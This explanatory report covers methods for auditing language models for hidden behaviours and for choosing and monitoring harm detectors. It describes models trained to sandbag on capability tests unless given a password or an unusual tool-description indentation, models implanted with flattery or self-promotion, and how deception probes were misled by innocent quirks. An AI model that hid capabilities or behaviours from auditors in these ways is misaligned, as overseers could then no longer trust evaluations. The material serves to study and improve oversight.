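In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made a related check before their audit instead of after it. Their method trains a small, random share of a model's adjustable parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model with a hidden tendency should pick up the behaviour faster than one without it.

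To test the method on AuditBench, they first needed models that clearly had their supposed behaviours. They used a smaller set that Sheshadri and colleagues had built on Qwen3-14B, taking the versions trained on transcripts with KTO. They registered two criteria in advance:

- The model had to show the behaviour on more than 50 percent of prompts designed to trigger it.
- Its rate had to exceed that of the ordinary Qwen3-14B by more than 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval.

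Seven of the 13 models passed. Those that failed included the ones meant to flatter users, defer to users' mistakes, promote themselves and favour Russia. A failure doesn't prove that the training had no effect. If ordinary Qwen3-14B flatters people a lot, a model trained to flatter would be unlikely to meet the second criterion. Such a model would also be a poor test of an auditing tool, because there would be little unusual to find.

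These results don't transfer directly to the main AuditBench models, which are larger and built on Llama. In those models, flattery and self-promotion were among the easiest behaviours for the agent to find. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 models showed their behaviours more than the original Llama did, but that is a weaker requirement. If some of them would fail the stricter test, part of the low success rate in the hardest group reflects weak behaviours rather than weak tools.

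Kane and colleagues' method separated all seven remaining models from ordinary Qwen3-14B, most clearly when they trained 10 to 20 percent of the adjustable parameters. Their training examples resembled the hidden behaviours but didn't match them exactly. An auditor using this method must still suspect the right kind of behaviour beforehand, which AuditBench's investigator does not. Kane and colleagues also didn't measure false positive or false negative rates, or compare the method with other auditing tools.

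### Human auditors and sandbagging models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes two games that tested human investigators. In these games, a red team prepared five models, only some of which deliberately underperformed on capability tests, and a blue team had to work out which ones did.

In the trial game, the red team made only a token effort. Reading transcripts and trying different prompts mostly worked, although the blue team missed one of the two sandbagging models. For the final game, the red team trained two versions of Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. One, Cedar, underperformed on many tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and its "password" was an unusual indentation in the description of its tools. The three models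 that weren't sandbagging had distracting quirks. One overused double negatives, one switched languages in the middle of its reasoning, and one was Llama 3.1 8B with inert layers added to make it look bigger.

The blue team spent 160 person-hours on the five models and classified one correctly. It caught Oak, but it also flagged all three innocent models and declared Cedar the only one safe to deploy. In a second phase, it could also train the models, and after another 80 person-hours it classified two correctly, catching Cedar and clearing one innocent model. It was no longer confident about Oak. With only five models, neither result is clearly different from guessing, since coin flips would classify one or none correctly about 19 percent of the time.

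The human blue team faced a similar tool-to-agent gap. Probes for deception, based on the Apollo recipe, correctly pointed to Cedar on many tasks, but they also reacted to the double negatives, and the team had no good way to tell which signals to trust. It relied mainly on transcripts and prompting, although Taylor and colleagues judge that the probes would have led to somewhat better predictions. Better evidence of how often the probes raised false alarms on odd but innocent models might have changed that decision, but AuditBench could not have provided it because it has no innocent models.

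The most effective technique was to train a model on one correct answer from the test. This restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The blue team ran out of time to try it on the hacking challenges, but later analysis suggested that it would have exposed Oak.

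Taylor and colleagues warn that a model trained to respond to a password may be easier to restore to full performance than one that underperforms for its own reasons. A model trained directly to sandbag also has no need to write out reasoning about it. A model that did write out such reasoning might be easier to catch because investigators could read it, or harder to catch if it adapted to the investigation.

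## A procedure for choosing and tuning a method

The best tool on AuditBench depended on how its target models were trained, and judges and lie detectors have also changed places from one context to another. Evaluators still have to pick a method before they have seen every system they will use it on. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the use, and decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss.
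2. Drop the methods that need unavailable access or cost too much.
3. Tune the remaining methods on some contexts.
4. Select one by its results on other contexts.
5. Measure it once on contexts that played no part in the tuning or selection.

Suppose a company wants to detect harmful responses from its AI products. (The numbers here are invented.) About 20 of every 1,000 responses are harmful, and the company considers one miss as bad as ten false alarms. A method's loss is therefore its false alarms per 1,000 responses plus ten times its misses. The company has labelled cases from five contexts and can spend $5 per 1,000 responses. The table gives each method's loss in each context, after tuning on the other four.

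| Method | Price per 1,000 | Direct requests | Disguised requests | Stories | Long documents | Agent transcripts | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | $0.20 | 18 | 60 | 70 | 62 | 80 | 58.0 |
| Probe | $0.10 | 20 | 28 | 24 | 30 | 90 | 38.4 |
| Small judge | $4 | 26 | 40 | 40 | 54 | 50 | 42.0 |
| Large judge | $15 | 14 | 20 | 20 | 26 | 30 | 22.0 |

The large judge has the lowest loss everywhere, but it exceeds the budget. The company should question the budget before applying it. If a false alarm costs $1 of a reviewer's time and a miss therefore counts as $10, the large judge costs $37 per 1,000 responses in fees and errors, while the probe costs $38.50. A cascade might also make the large judge affordable by sending it only the uncertain cases.

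Limited access can simplify the choice. An outside auditor who has only the text would also have to drop the probe, and the small judge would then outperform the guard model in every context except direct requests.

### Splitting by context

Evaluators usually split data by individual case. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends three separate sets: two to five items for exploration, 70 to 80 percent of the items for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent for the final evaluation. It calls tuning on the data used for the reported result one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

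Splitting the data by case keeps a method from being tested on the exact cases it was tuned on, but both sets still contain the same contexts. If half of the agent transcripts are in the tuning set, the probe can learn what harm looks like in those transcripts, and its test score will be a poor guide to how well it works on a product that wasn't in the data. Fomin's probe for malicious prompts did clearly worse on datasets left out of its training.

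What to leave out depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. AuditBench has 14 behaviours, each implanted in four ways:

- To test a tool on a new behaviour, an evaluator would hold out all four models with that behaviour.
- To test it on a new training method, the evaluator would hold out all 14 models trained that way.
- To test it on both at once, the evaluator would test on the one model that combines the new behaviour with the new method, tune on the 39 models that share neither, and leave the other 16 unused.

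AuditBench's 56 main models are all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, so no split of them can show how well a tool would work on a new model family.

### Leaving out one context at a time

With five contexts, the company could tune on two, select on two and measure on one. But a single test context is a weak basis for a decision, and the result would depend heavily on which one it was. Nested selection uses every context as the test in turn:

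1. Set one context aside.
2. For each of the other four, tune every method on the remaining three and score it on that one.
3. Choose the method with the lowest average loss over the four.
4. Tune the chosen method on all four, then score it once on the context set aside.
5. Repeat with a different context set aside.

For simplicity, the next table assumes that a method does equally well whether it is tuned on three contexts or four. It omits the guard model, which never comes close to winning.

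| Context set aside | Probe, average on the others | Small judge, average on the others | Choice | Loss in the context set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 43.0 | 46.0 | Probe | 20 |
| Disguised requests | 41.0 | 42.5 | Probe | 28 |
| Stories | 42.0 | 42.5 | Probe | 24 |
| Long documents | 40.5 | 39.0 | Small judge | 54 |
| Agent transcripts | 25.5 | 40.0 | Probe | 90 |

The average of the last column, 43.2, estimates how well the company's way of choosing would work in a new context. The probe's own average of 38.4 is too optimistic an estimate of this, because the company used the same five results to pick the probe.

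For its final choice, the company applies the same rule to all five contexts. The rule selects the probe, which the company then tunes on all five. The 43.2 is a valid estimate only if the company made every choice inside the loop. If an engineer designed the probe after reading the agent transcripts, holding them out later doesn't remove their influence on the design, and only a new context can provide a clean test.

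### Regret and three ways to choose

Regret is a method's loss in a context minus the loss of the best available method there. On long documents, the small judge's loss is 54 and the best method, the probe, has a loss of 30, so the small judge's regret is 24. Ranking methods by average regret gives the same order as ranking them by average loss, because in each context regret subtracts the same amount from every method's loss. Ranking by largest regret can give a different order.

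It's also more useful than the largest loss. If every method does badly in some context, the largest loss depends mostly on that context, where the choice of method makes little difference.

The next table compares the three affordable methods with a combination that flags a response if either the guard model or the probe does. Regret is relative to the best of those three methods.

| Method | Direct requests | Disguised requests | Stories | Long documents | Agent transcripts | Average loss | Largest regret |
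|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 0 | 32 | 46 | 32 | 30 | 58.0 | 46 |
| Probe | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 38.4 | 40 |
| Small judge | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 0 | 42.0 | 24 |
| Guard model + probe, few shared misses | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 34.4 | 10 |
| Guard model + probe, many shared misses | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 40 | 46.4 | 40 |

Among the single methods, the best average belongs to the probe and the smallest worst-case regret to the small judge.

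Choosing the method with the lowest average loss is the right rule when one organisation bears all the losses and knows roughly how often each context will occur. The average should weight each context by its share of the traffic. In this example, the probe has a lower average loss than the small judge when agent transcripts make up less than about 27 percent of responses.

Worst-case regret suits an evaluator who will use the method in one context but can't predict which. An auditing firm that ships one tool to many clients is in this position, because a client with an agent product gains nothing from the probe's good results on stories.

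However, this rule protects only against contexts that are in the table. If the table left out the agent transcripts, the probe's largest regret would be 2 and the small judge's would be 24. The rule would then also pick the probe, and the client with the agent product would be no better off. This limitation is serious because most safety tests cover only predefined, known risks. Yu and colleagues found this to be true of 81 percent of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed.

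A combination can do better than any of its parts if they make different mistakes. On agent transcripts, the probe misses 8 harmful responses per 1,000 and the guard model misses 7, and each raises 10 false alarms. If they share 4 misses and no false alarms, the combination misses 4 and raises 20 false alarms, for a loss of 60. If they instead share all 7 of the guard model's misses, the loss is 90, no better than the probe alone.

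The individual scores can't distinguish these two cases, so the company has to count the shared misses, preferably in contexts it didn't use to pick the pair. The guard model is the worst single method on average, but it may combine well with the probe because it reads text instead of activations. The shared failures in Schwinn and colleagues' study suggest that several judges may be a worse combination.

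Combining methods this way also depends on misses being worse than false alarms. If they were equally bad, the combination with few shared misses would have a loss of 24 on agent transcripts, compared with 18 for the probe alone. Three methods also make three possible pairs, so the company would be choosing from six options, and nested selection has to cover all of them.

### Limiting looks at the test set

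If an evaluator changes a method after it fails the final test and then retests it on the same cases, those cases have become a development set and can no longer serve as a final test.

A few repeated attempts are safe if the person who holds the test set replies only "pass" or "fail" and the evaluator stops at the first pass. Before each new attempt, the evaluator has then learned only that the earlier ones failed, so the scores can't guide the evaluator in any other way. To allow for three attempts, the holder can use 98.3 percent confidence intervals instead of 95 percent ones, which makes them about 22 percent wider. The rule has to be fixed beforehand, and the intervals still need enough independent contexts.

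Keeping the test set private also prevents developers from training on it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is launching a programme that tests volunteered AI models on unseen data in a closed environment to reduce the risk of contamination. Its first three tasks involve image analysis rather than safety.

Private test sets also become less reliable with repeated use, because participants learn something from each result. The organizers can replace the test set regularly and release the old one for development. Scoring a few unchanged methods on both sets shows whether the new one is harder, so that lower scores aren't mistaken for a decline in the methods.

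Outsiders can't check a secret test, so they can't tell whether its labels are wrong, its cases are unrepresentative, or the holder changed it after seeing the results. If the holder publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, before running the test, anyone can detect changes by recomputing the hash once the test is released. Releasing old test sets also lets critics examine the labels, but only after people have relied on the results. For a current test, an independent reviewer has to inspect the cases in confidence.

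### Preregistration and reporting

Preregistration means writing down the plan before collecting the data. The international network's guide describes evaluators as documenting, reviewing and approving both the experiments and draft reports of the results before they start work on the model to be tested. To choose an evaluation method, the plan should fix:

- the use, the error weights and the budget
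- the candidate methods and how much tuning each will get
- the contexts for tuning, selection and the final test
- the selection rule, and what result would change the decision.

In the example, a company that saw the results first could defend either the probe or the small judge by naming the rule that favours it. Preregistration prevents this, and although the company can still run other analyses later, readers can tell which analyses were planned.

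The report should then give the results for each context, with intervals, as well as the average. A reader with an agent product needs to see the probe's loss of 90, which isn't visible in the average of 38.4. The report should also say how many variants of each method the evaluators tried, including failed attempts, and how many times they looked at the test set. Without these numbers, readers can't judge how much of a score might be luck.

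Current practice falls short of this. Yu and colleagues note that safety benchmarks typically give point estimates without confidence intervals, and that only 34 percent explicitly specify the risks they cover. They recommend calling a benchmark result an "observed frequency" instead of a probability, because it measures behavior on the tested prompts, not the chance of harm in use.

Intervals for the average have to reflect how much results vary between contexts. The probe's losses range from 20 to 90 across contexts, so its average in new contexts would be uncertain even if thousands of cases per context made each loss very precise. A generalised linear mixed model can estimate this variation alongside ordinary sampling error. NIST applied mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, and reports that in many cases the mixed models measure uncertainty more precisely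 than current techniques.

### Too few contexts and too little money

Five contexts are too few to establish which method is better on average. The small judge's average loss is 3.6 higher than the probe's, but a rough 95 percent interval for that difference in new contexts runs from 28 lower to 35 higher. With this much variation, confirming a difference of 3.6 would take nearly 200 independent contexts, which is more than most safety evaluators will ever have.

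This objection is correct, and no way of splitting the data resolves it. The company can still choose the probe because it costs a fortieth as much, but it shouldn't claim that the probe is more accurate in general.

A narrower question is much easier to answer, so a company that knows it will use the method on agent transcripts can compare methods there. The probe misses 40 percent of the harmful transcripts and the small judge misses 15 percent. About 50 labelled harmful transcripts would probably be enough to detect that difference. At a rate of 20 harmful transcripts per 1,000, finding 50 in random traffic would mean labelling about 2,500, so the company might have to create some and accept that they may be less realistic.

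Nested selection also takes more tuning than a single split, though it needs no extra labels. For three methods and five contexts, it takes 46 rounds of tuning, including the final one, instead of three. The extra rounds are trivial if tuning only means setting a threshold on saved scores, but they add a lot of computation if each round is an automated search over thousands of designs. In that case, an evaluator might run the search once, on contexts reserved for it, and use the nested procedure only to set thresholds and choose the method. According to the international network's guide, evaluators with few resources have to prioritise, but the guide doesn't specify which practices they should put first.

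### Official guidance

Official documents cover some of this procedure, though they are mostly about testing AI models, not choosing among evaluation methods. In January 2026, NIST published NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidelines for automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It also warns that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective.

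The international network, whose members include the US, the UK and the EU, built its guide on this draft. Under the guide, evaluators should justify using automated grading, since it can push them towards testing whatever a machine can easily score. They should check a judge against human verdicts on a representative sample, compare it with simpler rule-based scoring, and record which settings they tried and discarded. The guide mainly covers capability tests and excludes tests of safeguards and of a model's tendency to misbehave, so applying its rules to safety methods goes beyond its stated scope. It splits data by item and doesn't require evaluators to hold out whole contexts.

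The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can show they comply with the AI Act by following it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

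Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories must use evaluation methods that are appropriate for the model and the risk, and their evaluations must have three properties:

- Internal validity: the results are as accurate as possible in the test setting. The code's examples of evidence include large samples, separate training and test data, and repeated runs under different conditions.
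- External validity: the results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. Developers can support this by documenting how the test differs from real use and how diverse it is.
- Reproducibility: others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Developers can show this by securely giving test data to the EU's AI Office, which is another way to have a secret test checked.

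The code doesn't specify whether to separate data by case or by context. A developer could therefore cite a random split as evidence of internal validity, though it would be weak evidence of external validity.

The code's rules on access affect which methods are possible. Evaluation teams must have adequate access, which can include activations and the raw scores behind a model's outputs. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Developers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of independent evaluators' test runs without permission, which helps protect private test sets.

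### Checking for changes in use

A method chosen carefully can stop working when its provider updates the model behind it. If a judge's scores fall, the product may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to tell these apart:

1. A cheap judge scores every output, and a strong judge scores a sample of them.
2. The evaluator also keeps a fixed set of "anchors", outputs that people have already labelled.
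3. After every few outputs, the strong judge scores a randomly chosen anchor again.
4. If the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge has changed, because the anchors can't.

An alarm about the product counts as a real decline only if no alarm about the judge comes before it or within a set number of outputs afterwards.

Checking for a change after every score creates many chances for a false alarm. An ordinary statistical test used this way raised an alarm in 75 percent of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's test works like a series of bets that the gap has moved, starting with a stake of 1. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 100, which would trigger an alarm, is at most 1 percent. Li ran ten such tests, one in each direction for each of five quality ratings, so the total chance of a false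 alarm is at most 10 percent, however long the monitoring continues.

Detecting a decline in the product cost between 21 and 43 percent as much as running the strong judge on everything. These settings missed some declines, and one that cost 43 percent missed the decline in 28 percent of runs. Telling a worse product from a changed judge raised the cost to about 64 percent, with 200 anchors and one anchor rescored after every five outputs. A version that cost 21 percent missed most declines in the product.

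Li tested the 64 percent version on two real changes to a judge. When a newer Gemini model replaced the original judge, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. When the judge received stricter instructions and the waiting period was 300 outputs, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on answers and all 120 on summaries. The number of anchors was crucial. In a simulated change to the judge, with 50 anchors, one check every 20 outputs and a shorter waiting period, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on answers.

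These experiments used quality ratings, and safety is harder to monitor this way because harm is rare. Li's monitor tolerates a fall of up to 5 percentage points in the average score. If harmful responses doubled from 20 to 40 per 1,000, the share of safe responses would fall by only 2 points, which the monitor isn't designed to detect. A safety monitor would need a much smaller tolerance, and therefore more data.

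Anchors also can't show that a judge is failing in a new context. If the company launched a coding agent, the judge's scores on old chatbot replies would stay the same even if it scored most of the agent's transcripts wrongly. If those scores were too harsh, the monitor would register the judge's error as a problem with the product. The company would have to label some of the new transcripts, including ones the judge had passed, and add them to its table as a sixth context before deciding whether to keep the method.
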